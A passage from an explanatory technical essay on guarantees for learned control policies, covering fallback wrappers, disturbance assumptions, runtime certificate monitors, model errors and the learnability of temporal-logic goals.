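The inheritance theorem applies to every row. In the Almost Open setting, the chance of random acceptance drops below 1% only after about 8,850 steps, or more than seven minutes, so the fallback rarely takes control in a ten-second episode. Malaniya and colleagues rightly see no contradiction between the theorem and the low success rates, since the theorem concerns eventual behaviour. But an operator who knew only that the theorem applied couldn't tell the setting that succeeded in every trial from the one that failed in 98% of them.

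The Conservative result is also less impressive than it looks. The fallback supplied almost every action, so the average return was −372, compared with −373 for the fallback alone. Relying on the fallback was sensible because the wrapper detected no useful contribution from the base policy, but the result gives no reason to add a wrapper.

The reason to install one appears with the strong base policies. The following table gives the average return, with the share of trials that reached the goal in brackets:

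| Task | Fallback alone | Strong base policy alone | Wrapper, Guarded setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

In the treasure task, the Guarded setting raised the average return from −30 under the fallback to 33, about the same as the base policy alone. Across all tasks and settings with a strong base policy, the wrapper had a significantly higher return than the fallback in 23 of 24 cases. In nine of them, it significantly outperformed both of its components. The combination can outperform either part because the two are good at different stages. On the pendulum, for example, the base policy may swing the pendulum up efficiently but then fail to hold it upright, which the fallback can do.

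A poor base policy can still do considerable damage before the fallback gets the agent to the goal. With the weak base policy in the underwater task, the Guarded setting reached the goal in all 100 trials, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback. Across the four tasks, weak base policies made the wrapper's return significantly worse than the fallback's in 15 of 24 cases and significantly better in only one. The inherited guarantee doesn't protect the return or anything else that happens on the way. Malaniya and colleagues state that it doesn't establish collision avoidance or any other safety property.

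They also added random noise to the critic, and the wrapper still reached the goal in every trial, as reported earlier. With noise 200 times as large as ν, the average return in the underwater task fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly what the fallback achieves alone. Independent noise soon produces an unusually high reading, which the wrapper stores as v†, and later readings rarely exceed it. This kind of error therefore mostly hands control to the fallback, which helps explain why the wrapper kept reaching the goal. A critic that consistently overrates bad states would be a harder test, because its readings could keep rising as the agent moved away from the goal.

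The trials of the treasure task test only whether the robot arrives at the goal region, while the property in the theorem also requires it to stay near the goal. An episode ends as soon as the robot enters the region. If the episode continued, the robot would drive out again, because it moves at a fixed speed and can't stop, and its fallback steers straight at the goal point.

### One trap state is enough

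The theorem assumes that the fallback fails with probability at most ε. In CALF-Wrapper, this assumption leaves no room for bad luck, even when ε is above zero, because the fallback is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends on the current state and not on the time.

By the earlier argument from Lévy's zero-one law, a stationary fallback that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state reaches it with probability 1 from every state. A single inescapable trap therefore falsifies the assumption for every ε below 1. If the modelled states include a courier lying broken at the foot of the stairs, no fallback for that courier satisfies the theorem's assumption. Malaniya and colleagues don't mention this consequence. Their definition introduces ε as an allowance for failure, so a designer could easily conclude that a fallback that works 99% of the time is acceptable.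 But if the true success rate from some state is 99%, there must be other states from which the fallback almost always fails, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Osinenko and colleagues suggest two ways to justify a fallback. The first is to derive it with classical control methods, which come with their own proofs. The second is to test it from randomly chosen starting states and apply a statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality. Testing gives only limited support, because the result describes typical starts and runs of the tested length, while the theorem requires the fallback to succeed from every state in which the base policy might leave the system.

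A designer can try to repair the assumption by leaving trap states out of the model. The theorem then requires that the agent never leave the remaining states, whichever policy is acting, and that the fallback always succeed from them. For the courier, somebody would have to prove that the base policy can't drive it over the edge of the stairs. This is a safety property of the learned policy, which the wrapper can't establish.

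Limiting the number of base-policy actions doesn't solve the problem either, because a finite number of mistakes is harmless only if the fallback can undo all of them. If each action has a 0.1% risk of causing an irreversible fall, 100 actions have a risk of almost 10%, and the pendulum's default settings allow more than 25,000.

Shielding therefore complements the wrapper well. A shield could keep the agent out of states from which the fallback can't recover, and the wrapper could ensure that the agent eventually reaches the goal. But a shield needs a model or a description of the dangerous actions, which the wrapper was designed to do without. Malaniya and colleagues leave to future work a method that guarantees both goal-reaching and such safety constraints.

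### What the learned policy contributes

The theorem guarantees the fallback's eventual behaviour by ensuring that the learned policy eventually stops acting, so one can object that it isn't about a learned agent at all. This matters little to an operator who deploys the combination, just as an aircraft passenger wants to arrive and doesn't much care which controller flew the plane. The learned policy is there to save time or energy along the way, and the results with strong base policies show that it can.

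The objection is stronger for an agent that runs continuously. Once a courier has reached its desk, v† is close to the highest value that the critic ever gives. If somebody then pushes the courier away, the critic's value must exceed v† before the critic condition lets the base policy act again, and random acceptances have become rare by then. Over a year of operation, such an agent behaves almost exactly like the fallback.

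The designer can avoid this by resetting the wrapper at the start of each delivery. The guarantee then applies to each delivery separately, as long as nobody resets the wrapper before the courier arrives. Resetting it every ten minutes, whether or not the courier has arrived, would let the base policy act infinitely often, and the proof would fail.

The other response is to use the fallback to train the learned policy and then remove it. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same switching rule during training. At first the fallback, called the baseline policy in the paper, chooses most of the actions. Between episodes, the method raises the probability of random acceptance and slows its decline within an episode, until the learned policy chooses every action and runs without the fallback from then on.

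Bolychev and colleagues report the highest goal-reaching rates among the methods they compared, both during training and after the handover. Under additional assumptions, they also derive a lower bound on the probability that the standalone policy reaches the goal region and stays there. Removing the fallback may reduce performance, but they show that the loss is limited under their assumptions.

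Some limit of this kind is possible because an assisted run and a standalone run are the same until the fallback acts. Suppose that 99% of assisted deliveries arrive within 20 minutes and that the fallback acts in 5% of deliveries. Removing the fallback can change the outcome of at most that 5%, so at least 94% of deliveries must arrive within 20 minutes under the learned policy alone.

This argument only works if the fallback is rarely needed. With the strong pendulum policy and the Guarded setting, the fallback still supplied 85% of the actions, so the wrapper's perfect success rate is no evidence that the base policy could reliably reach the goal alone. In its own trials, the base policy succeeded only 77% of the time. The argument also requires a deadline, because over an unlimited run even a rarely used fallback is likely to act at some point.

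Designers can also train the policy to reach the goal without any fallback. Malaniya and colleagues retrained their agents with a penalty that grew whenever failures exceeded 5%. The fully trained versions reached the goal in 100% of trials in three tasks and 99% in the treasure task. Early in training, the rates were 0% for the pendulum and 1% for the underwater vehicle, while the wrapper in its Guarded setting reached 100% at every stage. So the fallback added little to the observed success rate of well-trained policies, and it helped most with policies too unreliable to deploy alone.

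However, these success rates come from trials and don't prove that the retrained policies reach the goal from every state. An operator who wants that proof for a policy without a fallback has to use the certificates from the previous section and accept their drawbacks.

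## What is assumed about disturbances

A proof about a learned policy and a guarantee borrowed from a fallback policy both assume something about the disturbance w. Designers mainly use four kinds of assumption:

- *Bounded*: w always lies in a known set, such as |w| ≤ 0.1, and can take any value in that set at any step.
- *Random with a known distribution*: for example, each w is an independent draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1.
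- *Random with a partly known distribution*: the designer knows some features of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, but not its shape.
- *Adversarial*: an opponent chooses w to make the agent fail, within stated limits on strength and knowledge.

### Input-to-state stability

Under u = −0.5x with b = 1, the cart's next position is 0.5x(t) + w(t). Each later step halves the effect of an earlier disturbance, so all the disturbances together can displace the cart by at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times the largest of them. Therefore

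|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ·|x(0)| + 2·sup|w|

where sup|w| is the largest size of any disturbance so far. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, the second term is at most 0.2, so the cart settles within 0.2 of zero. A cart that starts at 10 is in the goal set |x| ≤ 0.25 from step 8 onward, since 10/2⁸ is below 0.05. For the same cart and disturbance, the earlier argument with V = |x| guaranteed arrival only within 400 steps, because it counted the smallest possible drop at every step.

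This inequality is a special case of input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, as Grüne (2004) notes in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*. For systems that move in steps, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define it by

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|w|)

Here β is a class KL function, as in the definition of uniform convergence, and γ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The first term bounds the effect of the starting point and shrinks to zero over time, and the second bounds the effect of the disturbances.

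Without disturbances, the second term vanishes and the inequality describes asymptotic stability. But an asymptotically stable system need not be ISS. *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + w. If w is zero, x converges to zero from any starting point. However, the arctangent never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 2 drives x to infinity. Similarly, if a cart's motor can move it at most one metre per step, a steady wind that pushes it 1.1 metres per step will carry it away without limit. The paper also describes a robot arm with a standard controller. The arm settles at any fixed target position, but some moving targets that stay within a bounded range cause a resonance that grows without limit.

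ISS is most useful when the designer's bound turns out to be wrong. The statement "if |w| ≤ 0.1 at every step, then |x| ≤ 0.25 from step 8 onward" implies nothing about a run in which a single disturbance measures 0.11. The ISS inequality still limits the cart's eventual distance from zero to 0.22, or to 0.26 if disturbances reach 0.13, which is one centimetre outside the goal set. It also covers rare violent shoves. If somebody pushes a settled cart by five metres, it ends up at most 5.1 metres from zero. Applying the inequality again from there shows that the cart is back in the goal set seven steps later if the disturbances after the push are at most 0.1.

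However, this requires knowing β and γ, and Sontag's definition requires only that such functions exist. A γ that multiplies every disturbance by 1,000 would also satisfy it, and then a ten-centimetre disturbance could leave the cart 100 metres away.

ISS also lets a designer use a learned policy without switching to a fallback. Suppose the learned policy adds a correction v to the cart's usual action −0.5x, so that v enters the equation exactly as w does. If |w| is at most 0.1 and the designer caps |v| at 0.025, then |v + w| is at most 0.125, and a cart in the goal set stays there whatever the learned policy does. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) applies this idea to a robot arm, deriving a hard limit on the learned actions from the base controller's ISS property. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided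 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the difference between a trained policy and the optimal one as a bounded disturbance. That approach needs a bound on the difference, which is harder to justify than a cap the designer imposes.

### What random noise allows

If w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, it has no largest possible value, so the ISS inequality gives no fixed limit. Such noise eventually pushes the cart out of any bounded set, so the cart has zero probability of staying in its goal set forever.

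The designer can still work out how often the cart is outside its goal set. If V = x², the expected value of V after the next step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so V falls in expectation by 0.75x² − 0.01. Schoellig and colleagues state a theorem which implies that the long-run average of 0.75x² is at most 0.01. The average of x² is therefore at most 0.0133, which corresponds to a typical distance from zero of about 0.115. With Gaussian noise, the cart's position is also Gaussian in the long run, so the cart is outside the goal set about 3% of the time and leaves it about once every 40 steps.

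Suppose the designer knows only that the disturbances are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) analyses systems under this kind of partial knowledge. The figure of 0.0133 still holds because its derivation didn't use the shape of the distribution. The figure of 3% no longer holds, but Chebyshev's inequality still limits the time outside the goal set to 0.0133/0.25², or about 21%.

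Both calculations assume that disturbances are independent over time, as do Cao and colleagues and Mazouz and colleagues. Suppose instead that w comes from a draught that stays constant all day but varies from day to day, with the same Gaussian distribution. The cart then settles at 2w. On about one day in five, |w| is above 0.125, so the cart settles outside its goal set and stays there until the next day. A histogram of disturbances collected over many days would look the same as one for independent noise.

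*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls a set probabilistically invariant at level p if a system that starts in the set has probability at least p of being in it at each later step. As in the earlier distinction, this probability is for each step, not for the whole run. The cart's goal set meets the definition with p = 0.89, even though the cart is certain to leave the set eventually. The worst case is the first step after starting at the set's edge.

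Over a limited period, the designer can treat Gaussian noise as bounded and accept a small probability that it exceeds the bound. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) defines a version of ISS that holds over any chosen finite period with probability as close to 1 as desired. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) uses a set that contains each disturbance with probability p, so the guarantee for a given step holds with probability at least p. To cover a whole run, the designer can divide the permitted probability of failure among the steps.

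Suppose a cart starts at zero and must stay in its goal set for 1,000 steps with probability 99%. If the designer divides the 1% chance of failure equally among the steps, each disturbance can exceed 0.125 metres with a probability of one in 100,000, so the standard deviation of the noise can be at most 2.8 centimetres. Dividing the 1% among the cart's positions instead raises that limit to 4.9 centimetres. The first method is more cautious because it allows for a long run of large pushes in the same direction, which independent noise almost never produces. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) makes the same criticism of treating noise as bounded, and derives a tighter limit directly from the distribution.

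The evidence for these assumptions also differs. A strict bound needs a physical reason, such as the maximum force of a motor, because measurements can't establish a maximum. If a million recorded disturbances are all below 0.1, the true rate of larger ones could still be three in a million (at 95% confidence), or about 95 in a year of one-second steps. A few hundred independent measurements are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10%, if extreme values are rare. But they provide almost no evidence about events with a probability of one in 100,000, on which the 1,000-step guarantee depends. Without a physical reason to expect Gaussian noise, the designer is extrapolating from common disturbances to rare ones.

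### The price of caution

The larger the assumed bound on disturbances, the less any policy can guarantee. For example, if w can reach 0.3, no policy can keep the cart within 0.25 of zero, because a single push can move it out of that range even from the centre.

If the motor is limited, assuming larger disturbances also reduces the set of starting positions that a guarantee can cover. Suppose the cart is near the crest of a hill, where its distance from the top doubles at each step unless the motor acts, and the motor can move it by at most one metre per step. If disturbances can reach size W, a cart at distance r can end up at 2r − 1 + W even with the motor at full power. So r must be at most 1 − W to keep the cart from running away.

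Without disturbances, some policy can hold the cart from anywhere within a metre of the top. With a disturbance bound of W = 0.2, the range shrinks to 0.8 metres, and with W = 0.5, to half a metre. Beyond W = 0.5, no safe position remains, because a single push from the top can carry the cart too far for the motor to recover. A designer who assumes W = 0.6 as a precaution can't prove that any policy will hold the cart, even if the real disturbances never exceed 0.1.

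*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives general conditions under which a disturbance set is too large for any policy to keep a system inside a required region. Checking such conditions before training can save a designer from trying to obtain a guarantee that no policy can satisfy.

Caution about disturbances can also worsen a controller's performance even when a suitable controller still exists. The method in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) designs a controller from recorded transitions, 20 of them in one experiment, each altered by an unknown disturbance. The controller has to suit every sequence of disturbances within the assumed bound, not only the one that occurred, so its performance declines as the bound grows. *Predefined-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear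 Systems* (2026) describes another drawback for a learned controller that must converge by a set time despite attacks and disturbances. Using a worst-case cost computed over a large operating region can require stronger corrections, which push the motors closer to their limits and require faster sampling.

### When disturbances respond to the agent

People's behaviour, unlike noise, may depend on what the agent is trying to do. Suppose somebody pushes the cart by ten centimetres at every step, and the goal set is now |x| ≤ 0.15. If the person tosses a coin to choose the direction, the cart's long-run position is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, so it is in the goal set three quarters of the time. If the person always pushes the cart away from zero, it settles 0.2 metres from zero and never returns to the goal set. But if half of the carts start on each side of zero, the recorded pushes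 have the same sizes and frequencies in both cases, so a noise model based only on those records would be the same for both people.

A worst-case proof covers both, since it applies to every sequence of disturbances within the bound. It makes no difference whether the sequence arises by chance or from somebody's plan. This is why control theorists often describe bounded disturbances as adversarial. When choosing a policy, they can then treat the problem as a game, in which the designer picks the policy with the lowest cost under the opponent's best response:

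value(x) = min over policies of max over disturbances of the cost from x

The game must also specify what each side can observe. A courier robot might meet a visitor in a corridor wide enough for two. Based on records of past encounters, we might model visitors as stepping left or right with equal probability. Under this noise model, any policy, even always trying the left side, gets the robot past the visitor within ten attempts with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

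A teenager who enjoys blocking the robot will soon notice that pattern and can use it to delay the robot indefinitely. If the robot picks its side at random and the teenager must choose at the same time, the probability of success is again 99.9%. If the teenager can wait to see which way the robot moves and still get there first, the probability is zero. The noise model leaves out this difference because it treats the visitor's choice as independent of the robot's policy.

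For a game, the designer therefore needs evidence about what people can do, such as how fast they move, how strong they are and what they can see. Records of past frequencies describe how people responded to the old policy, but people may respond differently to a new one, as the drivers in the example from Dalrymple and colleagues did once they got used to self-driving cars.

Treating everyone as an opponent is usually too pessimistic. Ten visitors who surround the courier can keep it from the desk all day, so no policy can guarantee arrival against them. But most visitors are also trying to get past the robot. A useful guarantee may have to assume some cooperation, for instance that pedestrians don't block the robot deliberately. It then doesn't cover people who do, such as the teenager.

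### Testing a certificate during operation

Any of these assumptions can fail after deployment, so it helps to test them while the agent is working. No finite record can disprove a promise of eventual arrival, but a certificate consists of conditions on individual steps, and a record can provide evidence against those. In a deterministic system, if V rises on even one step where it has to fall, the certificate is wrong. When disturbances are random, V has to fall only on average, so a single rise is only weak evidence against the certificate.

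Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, developed a monitor for the random case. It observes the states of the deployed system during a single run, without knowing the system's true dynamics, and works like a betting game:

1. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, it stakes part of its wealth on V falling by less than the certificate requires.
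3. After the step, its wealth grows or shrinks according to how V changed.
4. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

As long as the certificate's condition holds, the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average, no matter how it chooses its stakes. Since the monitor starts with £1, the probability that its wealth ever reaches £1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the alarm threshold is £20.

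Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step, it moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips back by the same amount with probability 1/4, so its distance falls by 0.005 on average. The monitor's score is +3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a forward step, which averages zero. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot reaches a slope where it slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by almost 10% per step, which takes it from 1 to 20 in about 32 steps.

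An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the robot will fail. If the probability of slipping rises only to 0.35, the certificate's condition no longer holds, but the robot still gets closer to the target by 0.003 per step on average and reaches it later than guaranteed.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitor with δ = 0.05 on systems whose behaviour they had changed after the certificate was complete. One version based its stakes on all recorded scores equally, while another gave more weight to scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm, with the median delay in observations in brackets where at least half of the runs did:

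| Change after certification | Equal weights | More weight on nearby states |
|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

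In the building and the tanks, the condition failed only in some states and held on average along the run, so the version with equal weights detected no violation. Across all 18 settings of these three systems, the version that gave nearby states more weight raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights. When the monitor tested only whether V avoided rising on average, the rates were 43% and 11% for 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates under altered dynamics.

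The limit on false alarms does not limit missed violations. With feedback 5% weaker, the condition failed at every step, but most runs ended without an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove how many observations are enough to detect a persistent violation. This number grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation a quarter as large can require 16 times as many. A day without an alarm does not confirm that the certificate is valid.

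Another approach is to verify the certificate's conditions while the system runs, in a region around its current state (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*). This avoids searching the whole state space, but it assures safety only for a limited period ahead.

Designers can retrain a policy using the violations a monitor finds. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) does this for deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. Its monitor flags each state where the system violates the safety requirement or a condition of the certificate, and the method retrains the policy and certificate networks on the flagged states.

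The test used a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. After the original training, the drone was outside the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. Retraining on data from 1,000 monitored runs raised this to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% when the monitor flagged only unsafe states. Certificate violations were therefore useful training data even when the drone had not yet entered an unsafe state.

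In a two-minute flight, the remaining 0.87% amounts to about one second in the unsafe set. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired policy and could in principle make it worse, although they never observed this. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time. The certificate's condition on how its value may change from one moment to the next held 45% of the time before the repair and 91% afterwards, so the certificate improved but is still not a proof.

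## What is assumed about the model

A bound on w limits the pushes the cart receives, but a proof also relies on the rest of the equation, which can be wrong. A parameter may have the wrong value, as when the motor is stronger than the designer believes. The equation may omit dynamics, such as a delay between a command and the movement it causes. It may also include a variable the agent can't observe, so the agent has to act on an estimate.

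### The wrong gain

Under u = −0.5x, the cart's next position is (1 − 0.5b)x + w. Without disturbances, it converges for b between 0 and 4, because only then does each step shrink the distance from zero. If |w| is at most 0.1, the cart's eventual distance from zero is at most

0.1 / (1 − |1 − 0.5b|)

| True b | Each step multiplies x by | Bound on the eventual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
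| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3.8 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4.2 | −1.1 | none |

At b = 3.8 the cart is still stable, but the one-metre bound is too wide for the goal set |x| ≤ 0.25. At b = 4.2 the cart overshoots by more each time. Even without disturbances, a cart that starts one centimetre from zero is more than ten metres away after 73 steps.

The guarantee of reaching the goal set and staying there holds for b strictly between 0.8 and 3.2. It therefore fails if the motor is 20% weaker than the nominal b = 1, but still holds if the motor is three times as strong. Instead of assuming a single value, the designer can assume a range, for example that b always stays between 0.9 and 3. V = |x| decreases outside the goal set for every b in that range, so the proof also covers a motor whose strength changes from step to step as the battery drains.

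No fixed multiple of x works for every range. If the motor might be wired backwards, b could be 1 or −1, and any policy u = −kx that brings one of these carts to zero drives the other away. The agent would have to find out the sign of b while it runs.

### Delays and the small-gain condition

Now suppose that the motor carries out each command one step late. The next position then depends on where the cart was a step earlier:

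x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5b·x(t−1)

This cart converges only for b between 0 and 2, half the earlier range. The upper limit falls to about 1.24 if commands arrive two steps late, and to about 0.89 if they arrive three steps late. With the three-step delay, the cart runs away even though the designer's value of b = 1 is exactly right. Measuring b more accurately would not help, because the real system's state includes the commands still waiting to take effect and the model has no variable for them.

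A designer who can't describe the omitted dynamics may still be able to bound their size. Suppose the motor moves the cart by u + e instead of u, and the error e is never more than Δ times the largest recent command. Since |u| is 0.5|x|, the error is at most 0.5Δ times the largest recent distance from zero. The previous section showed that disturbances displace this cart by at most twice their size. Going from distance to error and back to distance therefore multiplies the distance by at most 2 × 0.5Δ = Δ. If Δ is below 1, the effect of the error dies out.

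Control theorists call this a small-gain condition. The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, and a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. For a motor that delivers 70% of each movement immediately and 30% a step later, Δ is at most 0.6, so the condition proves that the cart converges, even if the designer doesn't know that the error is a delay.

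The condition is stricter than convergence requires. For a wrong value of b, Δ is |b − 1|, so the condition holds only for b between 0 and 2, although the cart converges for b up to 4. A motor that carries out every command one step late can have Δ = 2 and fail the condition, but the cart still converges at b = 1.

### Acting on an estimate

An agent that can't measure the whole state usually needs an estimator, which predicts the state from past actions and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator combines an optimal estimator of this kind, the Kalman filter, with the policy that would be optimal if the agent could observe the state. This combination is optimal when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

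*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG regulators have no guaranteed stability margins, so a small modelling error may be enough to destabilise one. By contrast, with the full state measured, the corresponding optimal controller in continuous time remains stable for any motor strength above half the nominal value.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures, with noise. The controller is optimal for the model, but the true strength of the motor is m times the value that the estimator uses. The loop is unstable whenever

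m > 1 + 1/(d·f), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances, and q is the weight of the state in the cost, relative to effort. If both are 1, a motor more than 5.6% too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an error of about 0.01% is enough. The estimator uses the nominal motor strength to predict the effect of each action, so when the actual strength differs, the controller's actions make the estimate wrong.

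In this example, assuming stronger disturbances or penalising effort less shrinks the margin, although designers often took these measures in the hope of making a controller less sensitive to errors. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margin of each LQG controller individually, and suggested giving up some of the estimator's accuracy to increase the margin. For goal-reaching guarantees, this means that even when a proof is correct and the policy is optimal, a very small error in the model can make the real system diverge.

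### Controllers that adapt

Adaptive controllers resemble today's learning agents in that they adjust their own parameters while running. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several such controllers keep the controlled system stable and make it follow a reference model, even if the system's parameters are unknown in advance.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examines what these proofs require. The designer doesn't need to know the system's parameters, but does need to know an upper limit on the order of its equations. The designer also needs to know its relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between a command and the measured output. Designers can rarely meet these requirements for real systems, whose response to fast signals depends on flexible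 parts, slow actuators and other details that models leave out.

The controller's weakness is how it adapts. It multiplies the tracking error by a measured signal, adds up the product over time to obtain a parameter, and multiplies that parameter by the signal again to produce a command. If the error and the signal oscillate together, with amplitudes of 0.1 and 1, their product averages 0.05. With an adaptation rate of 1, the parameter then rises by about 3 per minute for as long as the oscillation lasts. Rohrs and colleagues prove that this part of the loop has infinite gain, so it can't satisfy a small-gain condition, however slight the omitted dynamics are.

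In the model, the high gain does no harm because the rest of the loop never lags behind an oscillation by more than a quarter of a cycle. Dynamics that the model omits add to this lag. Once the total lag reaches half a cycle, the controller's corrections reinforce the error. The oscillation then grows without limit if the gain around the loop exceeds 1.

A command signal at certain frequencies can start this process. A persistent disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, can also start it, because the error never disappears and so the parameters keep drifting. Rohrs and colleagues give the hum from 60-hertz mains electricity as an example of an unavoidable disturbance. They describe their argument from infinite gain to instability as somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations.

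In the 1983 report version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that these controllers were unsuitable for practical use because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published. Between the two versions, other researchers proposed keeping the inputs varied enough for the controller to identify the system's parameters. This makes the modelled system converge exponentially, so it can tolerate some modelling error. But the tolerance may be extremely small, and the fast inputs that trigger the instability also count as varied, so the inputs have to vary mainly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

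Another remedy limits the adaptation itself. *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984) modifies the adaptation rule to restrain parameters that drift to large values. If the omitted dynamics are stable, all signals then remain bounded from any starting point, and the tracking error converges to a bounded set instead of to zero. Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) also published a robustness theorem, in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*. Later, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection, which keeps each parameter within fixed limits, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. They prove robustness to omitted dynamics for linear systems whose state the controller can measure, without the earlier restriction on where the system starts.

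The 1984 result shows that an operator may have to give up exact convergence to tolerate dynamics the model omits. A controller that always ends up within 20 centimetres of its target despite those omissions is more useful than one that converges exactly in the model but diverges on the real machine. However, the operator can accept the less exact controller only if the goal set allows a 20-centimetre error.

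### Tiny errors over an unlimited time

In the examples so far, an error in the model damages the guarantee by making the system unstable. A guarantee that the system will eventually reach its goal can also fail because of a model error too small to notice in any ordinary period of operation.

Suppose a courier robot waits in front of a locked door, and at each step somebody opens it with probability p. The courier never gets through if p is 0, but it eventually gets through with probability 1 if p is positive, however small. Raising p from 0 to 0.0001 therefore raises the probability of eventual success from 0 to 1, but it raises the probability of success within 1,000 steps only from 0 to about 9.5%.

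The same jump can reverse the choice of policy. Suppose the courier must never be hit by a vehicle. It can stay in a loading bay, which vehicles never enter, or try to reach a sealed yard by crossing a road where a vehicle is certain to hit it. Staying is the right choice. Now suppose the model is off by 0.0001, with a 0.0001 risk of being hit at each step in the bay and a 0.0001 chance of crossing safely. In the model, a courier that stays in the bay forever is certain to be hit eventually, so the best policy is to cross the road, which always fails in the real environment.

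*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves with a similar example that such a reversal is possible with any positive error, however small. A deadline removes the reversal here, because the courier in the bay has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps in the wrong model.

In general, a deadline limits how much errors in the model can change the probability of reaching the goal. If the model and the environment differ at any given step with probability at most 0.0001, they agree throughout 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. The probability of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps can therefore differ between them by at most 10 percentage points.

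Discounting works like a gradual deadline. If arrival is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the value of waiting at the door is about 0.01 when p is 0.0001, close to the value of 0 when p is 0. Alur and colleagues note that policies optimised for discounted rewards are robust, meaning that if the model is accurate enough, the policy that is best in the model is nearly best in the environment.

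But discounting changes the goal. Compare a slow policy that always arrives after exactly 1,000 steps with a reckless one that arrives at the next step half the time and otherwise breaks the robot. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slow policy has a value of 0.00004 and the reckless one 0.495. A factor closer to 1 would correct the ranking, but how close it must be depends on the environment. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can ensure, in every environment, that the policy most likely to reach the goal is optimal, even if the reward depends on the entire history. Average reward over an unlimited run can represent reaching and safety exactly, but it is as sensitive to small errors as the original goals are.

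### Which goals can an agent learn?

An agent that learns from experience has a limited number of observations, so its model of the environment always contains small errors. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) works out what these errors imply for goals in linear temporal logic (LTL).

Their standard for successful learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose chance of achieving the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of observations it needs may depend on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

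The proof uses two environments that are easy to confuse. In the courier example, the first has two buttons next to a door. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The best policy is to keep pressing the button that can open the door, which eventually works with probability 1, while a courier that keeps pressing the other button never gets in.

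As long as nothing happens during training, the learner can only guess. The probability that nothing happens in N presses is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, even if the learner can reset the door whenever it likes, and a guess is wrong half the time in one of the two environments. So the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

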